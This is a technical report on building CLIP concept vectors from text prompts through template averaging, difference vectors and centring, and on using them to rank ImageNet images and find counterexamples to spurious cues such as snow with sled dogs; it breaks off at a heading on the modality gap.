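# Concept vectors built from text prompts in CLIP, and their use to find images that break spurious correlations

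## Background: shared image and text embeddings, concept vectors and spurious correlations

A concept vector is a direction that stands for something a person can name, such as stripes, a colour or a snowy setting, in the numerical space where a neural network represents images. Researchers first built these vectors from example images. CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021, represents images and text in the same space, so researchers can build a concept vector from a written phrase alone.

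Researchers can use such vectors to search a dataset for things its labels leave out. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has about 1,300 training images per class. Suppose one class is a sled dog and most of its photographs show snow. To test whether a classifier recognises the dog or only the snow, a researcher needs the photographs without snow, perhaps a hundred of them, but the dataset has no snow labels. Checking 1,300 images by hand is tedious but possible, though not for every class and every setting that might matter. With a vector for "in snow", a computer can score and sort all 1,300 images, and the researcher can start with the lowest-scoring ones.

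### CLIP and cosine similarity

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) on 400 million pairs of images and text from the internet. An image encoder turns each image into a vector, and a text encoder does the same for each piece of text. A final linear layer on each side gives the two kinds of vector the same number of dimensions. The resulting vectors are called embeddings, and the space that contains both kinds is the joint embedding space.

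The usual measure of how well two embeddings match is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (a right angle) to 1 (the same direction). The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling the length of either vector doesn't change the similarity, because the formula divides the lengths out. People use the terms "concept vector" and "concept direction" interchangeably because only direction matters.

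Each training step takes a batch of 32,768 image–text pairs and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text, which gives more than a billion similarities. Training raises the similarities of the 32,768 real pairs and lowers the rest. Half of the loss measures how well the model picks the right text for each image from all the texts in the batch, and the other half measures how well it picks the right image for each text. Radford and colleagues had first tried to train a model to predict the exact words of each caption, but they dropped this approach because the model learned slowly. They attributed the difficulty to the wide variety of text that can accompany an image.

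CLIP learned to match photographs with texts, without being given a list of concepts. If its embedding of a photograph carries information about snow, that is because this information helped with the matching.

### Zero-shot classification

Radford and colleagues used the matching ability to classify images into categories for which the model had received no labelled examples, a procedure they call zero-shot classification. The first step is to put each class name into a prompt template, a sentence with a slot, such as "A photo of a {label}." The text encoder embeds the resulting sentences, the image encoder embeds the picture, and the class whose sentence has the highest cosine similarity with the picture wins. In the notation of *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026), with $x$ for the image, $y_i$ for a label and $p(y_i)$ for the label inside its template, the predicted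 class is

$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_{i}\ \cos\big(f_{\text{img}}(x),\,f_{\text{text}}(p(y_i))\big)$$

Radford and colleagues also convert the similarities into probabilities. They divide them by a learned constant, the temperature, and apply a softmax, which makes the results positive and ensures they add up to one. The temperature matters because the raw differences can be small. Say a photograph scores 0.29 with "a photo of a husky" and 0.21 with "a photo of an otter". Radford and colleagues limit the temperature so that dividing by it multiplies similarities by at most 100. At that limit, the gap of 0.08 becomes 8, and the softmax gives the husky more than 99.9% of the probability.

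The text encoder in effect produces a linear classifier. It turns each class sentence into a vector of weights, without fitting them to labelled images, and an image's score for a class is the dot product of its embedding with that class's weights.

Zero-shot classification compares one image with many texts, but the search for dogs without snow ranks many images against one text. Half of CLIP's training loss also compares each text with many images, so this use is plausible. However, a training batch contains unrelated images from the web, while the images ranked here all show the same kind of dog. CLIP may therefore be unable to tell a husky in snow from a husky on grass, even if it can tell a husky from an otter.

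### Concept activation vectors

The idea of a concept as a direction is older than CLIP. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the concept activation vector, or CAV, as a way to question an image classifier in terms that people understand. Their standard example is whether a network's recognition of zebras depends on stripes. The recipe goes as follows:

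1. Collect a positive set of images that show the concept, for instance photographs of striped things, and a negative set of random photographs.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations (the numbers the network computes) at one chosen layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the activations of the positive set from those of the negative set. Its boundary is a flat surface, a hyperplane, in the space of activations.
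4. Take the normal of that hyperplane, the vector at right angles to it, pointing to the side of the positive examples. This is the CAV.

Kim and colleagues then measure how the network's score for "zebra" changes when they move an image's activations slightly along the CAV. If $h$ is the zebra score as a function of the activations $f(x)$ and $v$ is the CAV scaled to length one, the sensitivity is the directional derivative $\nabla h(f(x))\cdot v$. The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the share of zebra images for which this derivative is positive.

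They also used CAVs to sort images, as a check that a vector represented the concept they intended. They ranked the images of one class by cosine similarity to the CAV and looked at the most and least similar ones. Ranking images within a class by concept therefore dates from the first CAV paper, though the purpose there was to inspect the vector, not to find unusual images.

Kim and colleagues acknowledged that any set of images, even a random one, yields a CAV. They therefore repeated the training, typically 500 times with new random negatives, and kept only concepts whose TCAV scores consistently differed from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) also describes holding the positive set fixed and drawing a new negative set for each CAV, and *$\alpha$-TCAV* (2026) treats the CAV as a random quantity because it varies with the sample. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee,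 Lanza and Wermter, 2023) mentions a variant that averages the activations of the positive images instead of training a classifier, so the choice of negatives matters less.

All of these versions need pictures of the concept. Collecting them for a single concept takes little work, since about 30 images from a search engine were enough for Kim and colleagues. But 200 candidate concepts at 30 images each would mean finding and checking 6,000 pictures before knowing whether any of the concepts matters. In *Text2Concept*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues call this step expensive and object that it scales poorly with the number of concepts. Using text removes the step, because each new concept needs only one more phrase.

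Text is also less ambiguous than example images. Photographs of snow tend to contain mountains, skis and winter coats as well, and a classifier that separates them from random photographs may pick up any of these. Radford and colleagues note, when comparing zero-shot classification with learning from a few examples, that a single image contains many visual concepts without indicating which one is meant, while language can specify the concept directly. The drawback is that the meaning of the phrase then depends on CLIP, whereas a person can look at a set of example images to see what went into the vector.

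### Spurious cues and counterexample images

The link between sled dogs and snow is a standard example of a spurious correlation. In an older example, photographs of cows mostly show pasture and photographs of camels mostly show desert, so a network trained on them may call a cow on sand a camel.

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, distinguish core visual features, which are always part of the object's definition, from spurious ones. A spurious feature is likely to appear with the object but is not part of it, such as fingers in pictures of a band aid. In this report, "spurious cue" means the same thing. Singla and Feizi first told paid online workers that a feature was spurious if one could remove it without changing the label. Workers then marked a dog's limbs as spurious, since a dog is still recognisable with its limbs out of view. Asking instead whether the feature was part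 of the object solved this problem.

They also give a formal version, in which the spurious features carry no further information about the label once the core features are known. They call this incomplete because it ignores other influences in real data, but it helps explain why networks use spurious cues. A network extracts the core features imperfectly, and a dog may be small, blurred or half hidden, so the snow in such a picture does give the network further information about the label.

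A spurious correlation is the statistical link in a dataset between a class and a spurious cue. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, trace such links mostly to the way people select data, which leaves some combinations of class and cue over-represented. Ordinary training does little to correct this because it minimises the average error. If 1,200 of the 1,300 sled dogs stand in snow, a classifier that gets all of those right and the other 100 wrong still scores 92% on the class, so the average doesn't reveal that it fails on every sled dog outside snow.

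In statistics, a "spurious" correlation is one that is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed how machine-learning papers use the word and found that very few rely on causal definitions. Researchers instead call a correlation spurious because it is irrelevant to the task, because it fails on new data, because a human would not use it, or because it does harm. A correlation can meet one of these criteria but not another. For example, sled dogs work in snow, so the correlation between the two is not an accident of sampling and might hold in new photographs from the same places. Calling it spurious is a judgment that a dog classifier should rely on the dog rather than the snow.

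A cue is therefore spurious only relative to a class. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) point out in *Spuriosity Rankings* that water is spurious for the class otter but not for the class lakeshore. Similarly, flowers are core for a daisy but spurious for a monarch butterfly. The concept vector for "water", however, is the same for every class. The lowest-scoring images in the otter class should show otters on land, which are what the search is meant to find. In the lakeshore class, the lowest-scoring images would more likely be odd crops and wrong labels. The score cannot distinguish these two cases, so someone has to decide for each class whether the concept is a spurious cue.

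A counterexample image shows a class without its usual spurious cue, such as an otter on land, or with the opposite cue, such as a waterbird against a forest. This definition depends only on the image and its class, so finding out whether a particular classifier gets the image wrong requires a separate test. An image can also be a counterexample for one cue and typical for another, such as a sled dog wearing its harness on bare ground.

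### Measuring a ranking

Researchers often use two statistics to compare a ranking by concept with human labels. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen image with the concept scores above a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Spearman rank correlation suits concepts that come in degrees. It is the ordinary correlation between the ranks of two sets of values, such as concept scores and human ratings of how much snow is visible, and ranges from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones.

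A ranking can have a high AUROC and still be poor for finding counterexamples. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, proved that correcting a mistake between neighbours in a ranking improves AUROC by the same amount wherever the mistake is. But someone searching for counterexamples looks at only one end of the ranking. The 1,200 dogs in snow and the 100 without make 120,000 pairs. If 20 of the dogs in snow are ranked at the very bottom and everything else is ordered perfectly, only 2,000 pairs are in the wrong order and the AUROC is above 0.98, but the first 20 pictures the searcher sees, starting from the bottom, all show snow.

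### From these parts to a method

Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) combined these ideas in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*. They computed concept vectors from text alone, compared them with images by cosine similarity, and extended the comparison to vision models trained without text. They also sorted the images within ImageNet classes by score, and noted that the images scoring lowest for "in snow" broke a common spurious correlation. That observation does not settle how best to turn a phrase into a vector, how faithfully the scores follow the concept, whether classifiers fail on the lowest-scoring images, or how to know which phrases to try.

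## Turning a phrase into a vector: templates, class names and averaging

CLIP's text encoder accepts any string, so the simplest concept vector for snow is the embedding of the words "in snow". Moayeri and colleagues instead wrote 7,000 sentences that mention snow and averaged their embeddings to produce a vector that reflects the snow, regardless of the object or the style of the picture. CLIP embeds thousands of short phrases in seconds, so the extra sentences add little time.

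### The recipe

Moayeri and colleagues took seven prompt templates from the original work on CLIP, with {} marking the slot to fill. The four that describe photographs are "a photo of the large {}", "a photo of the small {}", "a bad photo of the {}" and "itap of a {}" ("itap" is internet shorthand for "I took a picture"). The three that describe other kinds of picture are "art of the {}", "a {} in a video game" and "a origami {}".

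The procedure for "in snow" has four steps:

1. Append the phrase to each template, which gives "a photo of the large {} in snow" and six others.
2. Fill the slot with each of the 1,000 ImageNet class names. This makes 7 × 1,000 = 7,000 sentences.
3. Embed every sentence with CLIP's text encoder.
4. Average the 7,000 vectors.

If $T$ is the set of templates, $Y$ the set of class names and $s_{t,y,c}$ the sentence made from template $t$, class $y$ and concept $c$, the concept vector is

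$$v_c=\frac{1}{|T|\,|Y|}\sum_{t\in T}\sum_{y\in Y} f_{\text{text}}(s_{t,y,c})$$

Many of these sentences describe things that nobody has photographed, such as "a origami goldfish in snow". This is not a problem as long as adding "in snow" changes each sentence's embedding in roughly the same way.

The formula doesn't specify when to normalise vectors, or scale them to length one. If the sentence embeddings aren't normalised before averaging, longer embeddings count for more. For example, the average of (10, 0) and (0, 5) points 27 degrees from the first vector and 63 degrees from the second, while normalising both first would put the average halfway between them. Normalising the average itself doesn't change any ranking, because cosine similarity doesn't depend on length, but it does matter when adding or subtracting concept vectors.

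If every sentence and image embedding has length one, the dot product of an image embedding with the average sentence embedding equals the average of the image's 7,000 separate cosine similarities. Averaging the vectors therefore ranks images exactly as averaging the scores would, but it needs only 1,300 comparisons for a class of 1,300 images, instead of 9.1 million.

Moayeri and colleagues averaged over class names only for contexts such as "in snow" or "in a tree", which should mean the same whatever object is there. For most other concepts, such as "red food", they averaged over the templates alone. They also mention a variant for contexts that uses the word "object" in place of the class names, which reduces the number of sentences from 7,000 to seven. They say it gives similar results but give no figures.

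### Averaging over templates in the original CLIP work

Radford and colleagues introduced averaging over templates to classify images. They noticed two problems with embedding a bare class name. Captions in CLIP's training data are usually full sentences, so a single word is an unusual input. A single word can also be ambiguous. ImageNet, for example, has one class for the bird called a crane and another for the construction machine.

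Putting the class name into "A photo of a {label}." raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points. Averaging over 80 templates, including "a photo of a big {label}" and "a photo of a small {label}", added another 3.5 points. Across 36 datasets, better prompts and averaging raised accuracy by almost 5 points, which Radford and colleagues compare to the gain from four times more computing power. They averaged the embeddings rather than the resulting probabilities so that they could store a single vector per class.

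These gains are for class vectors, where the template varies and the class stays fixed. The recipe for "in snow" varies both the template and the class name while keeping the concept fixed. The CLIP results make similar gains plausible here but don't test for them.

### The additive model

Averaging should work if a sentence embedding is approximately a sum of separate parts:

$$f_{\text{text}}(s_{t,y,c})=m+a_t+b_y+k_c+r_{t,y,c}$$

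Here $m$ is the part shared by every sentence embedding, $a_t$ comes from the template, $b_y$ from the class name and $k_c$ from the concept. The remainder $r_{t,y,c}$ is the difference between the embedding and the sum of the other parts. It includes interactions, where two words together have a meaning that neither has alone.

Averaging over all templates and classes gives

$$v_c=m+\bar a+\bar b+k_c+\bar r_c$$

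where a bar marks an average. The common part and the concept part come through unchanged because they are in every sentence. The 1,000 class parts point in many directions and largely cancel, so $\bar b$ is much shorter than a typical $b_y$.

In *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (2023), Trager, Perera and colleagues worked out when embeddings have this additive form. If the embeddings have it, the vector from "husky on grass" to "husky in snow" equals the vector from "otter on grass" to "otter in snow", so the four embeddings form a parallelogram.

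Trager and colleagues suggest that CLIP might have this structure because of how it is trained. CLIP turns dot products into probabilities with an exponential function, which converts sums into products, so the sum of a husky part and a snow part corresponds to the product of two separate probabilities. Trager and colleagues also proved that, when the image embeddings span the whole space, the text embeddings are exactly additive if and only if the factors are conditionally independent given any image. Conditional independence here means that, for a given photograph, knowing that the caption names a husky does not change the probability that it also mentions snow. This is roughly true of ordinary photographs, since the picture usually shows whether each is present.

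They also proved that simple averages give the best least-squares additive approximation to a set of embeddings. They call the resulting vectors "ideal words". An ideal word differs from the word's own embedding because it depends on how the word combines with all the others in the list.

Trager and colleagues gave the prompt "a photo of a green house" to Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and the word "house" altered the meaning of "green". They then computed an ideal word for "green" by averaging over several objects. Adding it to the ideal word for "house" produced houses that were green in colour, because "green" names a colour with most objects. The demonstration used only a few pictures, but it shows why averaging over many class names could be safer than relying on one sentence, since an odd reading in one combination has little influence on an average of 1,000.

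A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Compositional Structures in Neural Embeddings and Interaction Decompositions* (Trager, Achille and colleagues, 2024), defines interactions precisely. It splits any set of embeddings into a mean, a term for each factor and terms for each combination of factors. The combination terms are defined to sum to zero over each factor involved, so averaging over every template and class leaves exactly the mean and the concept's own term. This works only because the definition counts any average effect of "in snow" across the list as part of the concept, which means that a different list of classes would give a different concept vector.

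### How well the model fits CLIP

Trager and colleagues ran a test that comes close to comparing the two variants of the recipe. They had CLIP choose the attribute for each image in two datasets whose labels pair an attribute with an object. One set of attribute vectors came from prompts such as "image of a [attribute] object", and the other from averaging prompts over the actual object names. CLIP picked the right attribute for 21.4% of images in MIT-States with the averaged vectors, against 19.3% with the "object" prompts. In UT Zappos, a collection of shoes, the figures were 19.2% and 10.3%.

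Class names therefore made a small difference in one dataset and almost doubled the accuracy in the other. The variants reportedly give similar results for "in snow", but they may not for every concept. The averaged vectors also did better than the full attribute–object sentences they came from, which scored 16.2% and 17.1%. For MIT-States, 360 averaged vectors replaced 28,175 sentence embeddings.

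Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested additivity with 5,000 pairs of an object and a background, such as "bird" and "swamp". They added the embeddings of "a photo of a bird" and "a photo of a swamp", then compared the sum with the embedding of "a photo of a bird, swamp". The average cosine similarity was 0.90 for CLIP ViT-B/16, the version Moayeri and colleagues used. It was 0.99 for Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector, and 0.79 for BERT, a language model in which a word's vector depends on its context.

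The 0.90 overstates the result because CLIP's text embeddings all resemble one another. In the same test, the two single-word prompts had an average similarity of 0.61. If a third, unrelated prompt also had a similarity of 0.61 with each of them, its similarity with their sum would be 0.68. The corresponding baseline for BERT is 0.72. CLIP's score is still well above its baseline, while BERT's is only slightly above its own, so the conclusion still holds, but by a smaller margin.

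Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, avoided this problem by measuring how much of the variation between embeddings the parts explain. They estimated a vector for each concept, such as a colour or a shape, by averaging the embeddings of all the captions that contained it. Sums of these vectors explained 83% to 84% of the variance in CLIP's embeddings of captions about two objects, leaving about a sixth unexplained even though the captions were simple and artificial. For an untrained text encoder with random weights, sums explained 39% to 56%. Part of the additivity therefore comes from captions sharing words, but training increases it considerably.

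A drawback of an additive text encoder is that it produces the same sum for "red cube and blue sphere" as for "blue cube and red sphere". Uselis and colleagues note that CLIP is poor at matching such captions to the right pictures. For the same reason, the word "in" probably contributes little to "in snow", so a photograph of a husky on a dry road with snowy mountains behind it may score nearly as high as one of a husky standing in a snowdrift.

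### What averaging leaves in

The largest thing that averaging fails to remove is the part the embeddings share. Zaazou and Thomas demonstrate this with images by pasting one object onto $K$ random backgrounds and averaging the image embeddings. The variance of the leftover background around the mean background fell in proportion to $1/K$, but the mean background stayed in the average however large $K$ was.

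By the same arithmetic, averaging over 1,000 class names should cancel the class part more completely than averaging over seven templates cancels the template part. If the names were a random sample, the leftover class part would be about 3% as long as a typical one ($1/\sqrt{1000}$). For seven random templates, the leftover template part would be about 38% as long as a typical one. Template parts are probably shorter than class parts, since Trager and colleagues found only a small difference between the vectors for "a photo of a" and "a picture of a". However, three of the seven templates mention origami, art or a video game, so the average leans slightly towards pictures that aren't ordinary photographs.

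The class names aren't a random sample either. About 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so roughly 12% of the sentences mention a dog. Whatever the breed names have in common remains in $\bar b$ and shifts the vector towards dogs. This could matter when ranking huskies, because a husky fills more of the picture in an indoor close-up than at a distance in a snowfield, so the shift wrongly raises the score of the indoor picture.

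If "in snow" has a special effect on the embeddings of dog breeds, perhaps because it suggests sledding, part of that effect remains in the average. But an effect specific to one class almost disappears, even when that is the class to be ranked. A researcher who wants to keep it could use only the sentences for that class, such as "a photo of a husky in snow". The resulting vector would fit huskies more closely, but it would depend on only seven sentences and couldn't be used to compare classes.

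The common part causes errors when images differ along its direction. If all images had the same amount of it, it would add the same number to every score and leave the order unchanged.

The following numbers are invented to illustrate this. Consider only two coordinates, a common axis and a snow axis, and suppose that the text and the images have nothing in common elsewhere. The text vector for "in snow" is (0.95, 0.30). Image A is (0.90, 0.10) and shows little snow. Image B is (0.70, 0.40) and shows much more. If the full vectors have length one, the cosine similarities are the dot products:

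$$\text{A: } 0.95\times0.90+0.30\times0.10=0.885$$

$$\text{B: } 0.95\times0.70+0.30\times0.40=0.785$$

Image A ranks higher even though B has four times as much snow. A's lead of 0.20 on the common axis adds 0.19 to its score, while B's lead of 0.30 on the snow axis adds only 0.09. Subtracting the vector of a neutral prompt, (0.95, 0), from the text vector leaves (0, 0.30). The dot products become 0.03 for A and 0.12 for B, so B now correctly ranks higher.

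A common coordinate as large as 0.95 is realistic for text. In the additive model, a similarity of 0.61 between prompts about different things means that their shared part has length $\sqrt{0.61}$, or about 0.78. Averaging removes the class parts and leaves the shared part at full length, so the shared part makes up more of the average than of any single prompt. If the snow part had length 0.25 and were perpendicular to the shared part, the average scaled to length one would be about (0.95, 0.31).

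The image coordinates are harder to judge because images and text occupy different regions of the joint embedding space (the modality gap), so images of the same class may not differ much along the text's common direction. The common part can reverse a ranking, as in the example, but measuring how often it does requires a comparison with labelled images.

### Difference vectors

The subtraction in the example carries over to the full recipe. Take the same 7,000 sentences without "in snow", average their embeddings to get a neutral vector $v_\varnothing$, and subtract:

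$$d_c=v_c-v_\varnothing=k_c+(\bar r_c-\bar r_\varnothing)$$

In the additive model, the common part and the leftover template and class parts cancel, which removes the tilts towards artwork and dogs. Only the concept part and the average interaction remain.

In *Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) built their concept vectors from such differences, using one pair of sentences per concept. Their method, CounTEX, embeds a neutral prompt, "A photo of object", and a target prompt that adds the concept. It subtracts the neutral embedding from the target embedding and scales the result to length one. The target prompt is "A photo of {} object" for colours and textures, "A photo of object on {}" for scenes and "A photo of object made of {}" for materials.

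CounTEX uses the vectors to explain a classifier's decisions. It calculates how much of each concept to add to or remove from an image's embedding to change the predicted class. This requires difference vectors, because adding a vector made up mostly of the common part would move every image in much the same direction, whatever the concept.

In one case, a classifier mistook a hippopotamus for a rhinoceros, and CounTEX indicated that the image needed more "water" and less "field". When Kim, Oh and colleagues edited the photograph's background to show water, the classifier gave the right answer. The two difference vectors had identified a background that affected the prediction, but one success doesn't show how often they would.

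Trager and colleagues measured how much subtraction helps in a search for pictures of a particular item of clothing, given a sentence about it and five example photographs. For a shirt, they took the embedding of a sentence about "a shirt", added the average embedding of the five photographs and subtracted the average embedding of shirts in general. This scored 37.0 on mean reciprocal rank, which is higher when the right picture appears nearer the top of the results. Without the subtraction, the score fell to 22.1. The vectors they subtracted came from images instead of text, but the reason for subtracting is the same.

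Subtraction makes quirks of wording matter more. Two embeddings of length one with a cosine similarity of 0.9 differ by a vector of length 0.45. The effect of a quirk in either sentence stays the same size, while the vector it distorts shrinks by more than half. Averaging over many pairs of sentences reduces this problem, so a difference of two large averages should be steadier than the difference between the single pair in CounTEX.

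The vector's meaning also depends on which prompt is subtracted. Subtracting a neutral prompt from "in snow" contrasts snow with no stated setting, while subtracting "on grass" contrasts snow with grass. With the second vector, a husky on a lawn would score lower than a husky on a sofa, although neither picture contains snow. Trager and colleagues note more generally that the origin of the embedding space has no special meaning, so concept vectors have meaning only relative to a reference.

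### Centring

Centring subtracts the average embedding of many concepts instead of a matching neutral sentence. Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *What Does Prompt Learning Change?*, use it to describe text embeddings as combinations of ordinary words. They embed 10,000 words that are frequent in image captions and compute the mean $\mu$. They then replace each word embedding $c_j$ with

$$\tilde c_j=\frac{c_j-\mu}{\lVert c_j-\mu\rVert}$$

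and treat the embeddings of prompts in the same way. They give the reason directly: CLIP's text embeddings share a large component, which could otherwise dominate the fit and hide the differences between concepts.

Centring is convenient when there are hundreds of concepts, because the same mean can be subtracted from every vector. But a mean of single words doesn't include template wording such as "a photo of the large", so subtracting it from the embedding of a templated sentence removes the common part and leaves the template part. For vectors made with the seven templates, it would be better to subtract the mean of many concepts embedded in those same templates.

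Dividing by the length hides how far each phrase is from the mean. Suppose one phrase differs from the mean by a vector of length 0.5 and another, which CLIP barely distinguishes from the average phrase, by a vector of length 0.1. After scaling, both vectors have length one, so the second looks as well defined as the first. The ranking for each phrase stays the same, but the length before scaling is worth recording because a small value may mean that CLIP has little information about the concept.

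### Sensitivity to wording

Concept vectors built from images vary with the images chosen. Kim, Oh and colleagues built two concept activation vectors for "stripe" from different random draws of 30 positive and 30 negative images, and the two had a cosine similarity of only 0.73. A phrase gives the same vector every time, but changing the wording changes the vector, so "in snow", "on snow" and "a snowy scene" all have different embeddings.

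Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, studied how much the template matters when CLIP and similar models classify images with spurious cues. Their datasets include Waterbirds, which has birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and CelebA, which has celebrity faces. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair and the spurious cue is gender. They compared three ways to use a set of 80 templates: averaging the scores from all of them, picking one at random, and picking one for each image with their own method, SAGE. SAGE chooses the template with the largest gap between the highest and lowest class scores. The table gives averages over five models, in per cent. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the combination of class and cue where a model does worst.

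| Templates used | Waterbirds, all images | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, all images | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 80 | 89.7 | 36.2 | 80.2 | 73.2 |
| One at random | 87.8 | 40.1 | 79.8 | 74.9 |
| One chosen by SAGE | 88.9 | 44.9 | 83.4 | 80.6 |

Averaging over all 80 templates gave slightly better overall accuracy than using a random template, in line with the original CLIP results, but lower accuracy on the worst group. The worst group in such data usually consists of counterexamples, such as images of waterbirds on land. A template set that works well on average can therefore work badly on the images that a search for counterexamples is meant to find.

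The best way to choose templates also varies between models. For CLIP ViT-B/32, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 23.5% with all 80 templates, 34.2% with one random template and 46.0% with SAGE. For the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, the order was reversed, at 48.4%, 45.8% and 41.3%. These figures are for classification, and the effect on rankings within a class could be smaller or larger.

In a more extreme example, Kamiya and colleagues used prompt learning, which replaces the words around the class name with vectors and adjusts those vectors on labelled images, here 16 per class. They kept both of CLIP's encoders fixed. Accuracy rose on all 11 datasets, by up to 60.3 percentage points on a dataset of satellite images. CLIP's image embeddings therefore contained far more usable information than the prompt "A photo of a {class}" had extracted.

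However, the learned prompts were hard to interpret. On average, only 1.6 of the ten words that best described a prompt before training were still in the top ten afterwards. For "Annual Crop Land", "farmland" and "crops" dropped out of the top ten, and "defend" and "baseman" entered it. Kamiya and colleagues caution that related words can replace one another in their analysis, so part of the change may be an artefact. Even so, a person may not recognise the concept in the vector that best separates the images, so optimising a concept vector for accuracy could undo the main advantage of building it from a readable phrase.

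Trying another phrase takes almost no work, so the simplest precaution is to build a separate vector from each of several wordings and compare the images at the bottom of each ranking. Images that appear there for every wording are less likely to be there because of one particular phrase. Averaging the vectors is also reasonable if the wordings are synonyms, but it works poorly for phrases about different things. *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering (2026)* describes a test in which researchers searched for artificial scenes by averaging the vectors of several objects, such as "large red rubber sphere". The right scene was among the first ten results for 9.4% of searches, compared with 23.0% for the ordinary CLIP baseline.

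### Negation

Moayeri and colleagues advise against negated queries, such as "not in snow" to find huskies without snow, because CLIP's text encoder often ignores negations. They observed this in their image searches but did not measure it. Uselis and colleagues also list negation among the weaknesses that earlier studies had reported in CLIP.

The additive model may explain this. If an embedding is close to a sum of word parts, "not in snow" contains the snow part plus some contribution from "not". Reversing the meaning would require flipping the snow part, and adding the same vector for "not" every time can't do that for every concept. Training also does little to teach the reversal, because captions mostly mention what is in a picture. In the invented example above, suppose that "not" lowers the snow coordinate from 0.30 to 0.25. After subtracting the neutral prompt, the vector still points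 towards snow, so the snowiest images still rank first.

Moayeri and colleagues therefore handle negation outside the text encoder. To find images of skis without snow or people, they built a separate vector for each concept and kept images that scored at least three standard deviations above the mean for skis and below set limits for snow and people. Ranking images within a class works the same way, with a low score for "in snow" replacing the phrase "not in snow".

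Reading the ranking from the bottom is equivalent to searching with the reversed vector, because $\cos(-v,x)=-\cos(v,x)$. Adding "not" to the prompt fails to produce this reversal. The researcher could instead name a different setting, such as "on grass", which gives CLIP something positive to match, but would then have to guess where the other huskies are. A search for grass would miss those on a beach or a sofa.

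## Comparing text vectors with images, in CLIP and in other vision models

In CLIP, a researcher can compare the vector for "in snow" with a photograph by computing one cosine similarity, although image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the joint embedding space. Most other vision models have no text encoder, so a researcher must first map their features into CLIP's space. The rankings published by Moayeri and colleagues use features mapped this way, and therefore depend on a second model and on the mapping as well as on CLIP.

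### The modality gap

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, embedded 5,000 photographs and their captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. CLIP's image embeddings fell in one region and its text embeddings in another, with no overlap. They defined the modality gap as the difference between the centres of the two regions:

$$\Delta_{\text{gap}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i$$

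Here $x_i$ is the embedding of an image and $y_i$ is the embedding of its caption, both scaled to length one. The gap had a length of 0.82. CLIP's training allows such a gap because the loss only compares similarities with one another. An image's embedding has to be closer to that of its own caption than to those of other captions, but the two don't have to coincide.

Liang and colleagues traced the gap to what they call the cone effect, in which each encoder's vectors occupy only a narrow cone of the space. The average cosine similarity between vectors was 0.47 for CLIP's image encoder and 0.51 for its text encoder, whereas vectors spread evenly in all directions would average about zero. Untrained networks show the effect even more strongly, and each random initialization produces a different cone. The image and text vectors therefore start out apart, and training keeps them apart. Other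 researchers disagree about the cause, and *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists rival explanations, including mismatched training pairs, the temperature, insufficient training and biased training data.

For ranking images, the cause matters less than whether the gap is the same for every image.

### When a constant offset leaves a ranking unchanged

Suppose the gap adds the same vector $g$ to every image embedding. The dot product with a concept vector $v$ becomes

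$$v\cdot(x+g)=v\cdot x+v\cdot g$$

The last term doesn't depend on the image, so the order of the images stays the same. Cosine similarity also divides by the length of $x+g$, so the order is certain to stay the same only if $x+g$ has the same length for every image.

If we instead add $g$ to the concept vector, each score increases by $g\cdot x$. As with the part that all text embeddings share, this is harmless only if the images don't differ along $g$. This condition also matters because the gap can be described as an offset of either the images or the text.

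Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language*, tested how closely CLIP meets these conditions. They subtracted the average image embedding from each image embedding and computed the cosine similarity between the result and the average gap. The similarity averaged 0.00, with a standard deviation of 0.06, so image embeddings barely differ in the direction of the gap.

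Even this small variation might matter within a class. The figures from Liang and colleagues imply that a typical text embedding has a coordinate of about 0.4 in size along the gap, while image coordinates vary by about 0.04, so the score varies by roughly their product, 0.02. This is too little to confuse a husky with an otter, but two huskies' scores for snow may differ by no more than that. Subtracting a neutral prompt's embedding from the concept vector removes most of the text's coordinate along the gap, and therefore most of this error.

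Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the gap is constant. They averaged it within each class and compared the direction of each class average with that of the overall average. The cosine similarity was 0.94 on MS-COCO and 0.83 on ImageNet, but only 0.70 for single image–caption pairs. Since 0.70 squared is 0.49, the constant offset accounts for about half of the squared distance between a photograph and its caption. Some of the other half is harmless, because a photograph shows many things its caption leaves out.

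The gap seriously harms searches that rank images and text together. In *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search* (2025), replacing 99% of the text documents with screenshots cut CLIP's performance from 0.22 to 0.02. The few remaining text documents rose to the top regardless of relevance, because CLIP gives text a higher similarity to text than to images. A ranking of huskies contains only images, so it avoids this problem.

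### Whether to remove the gap

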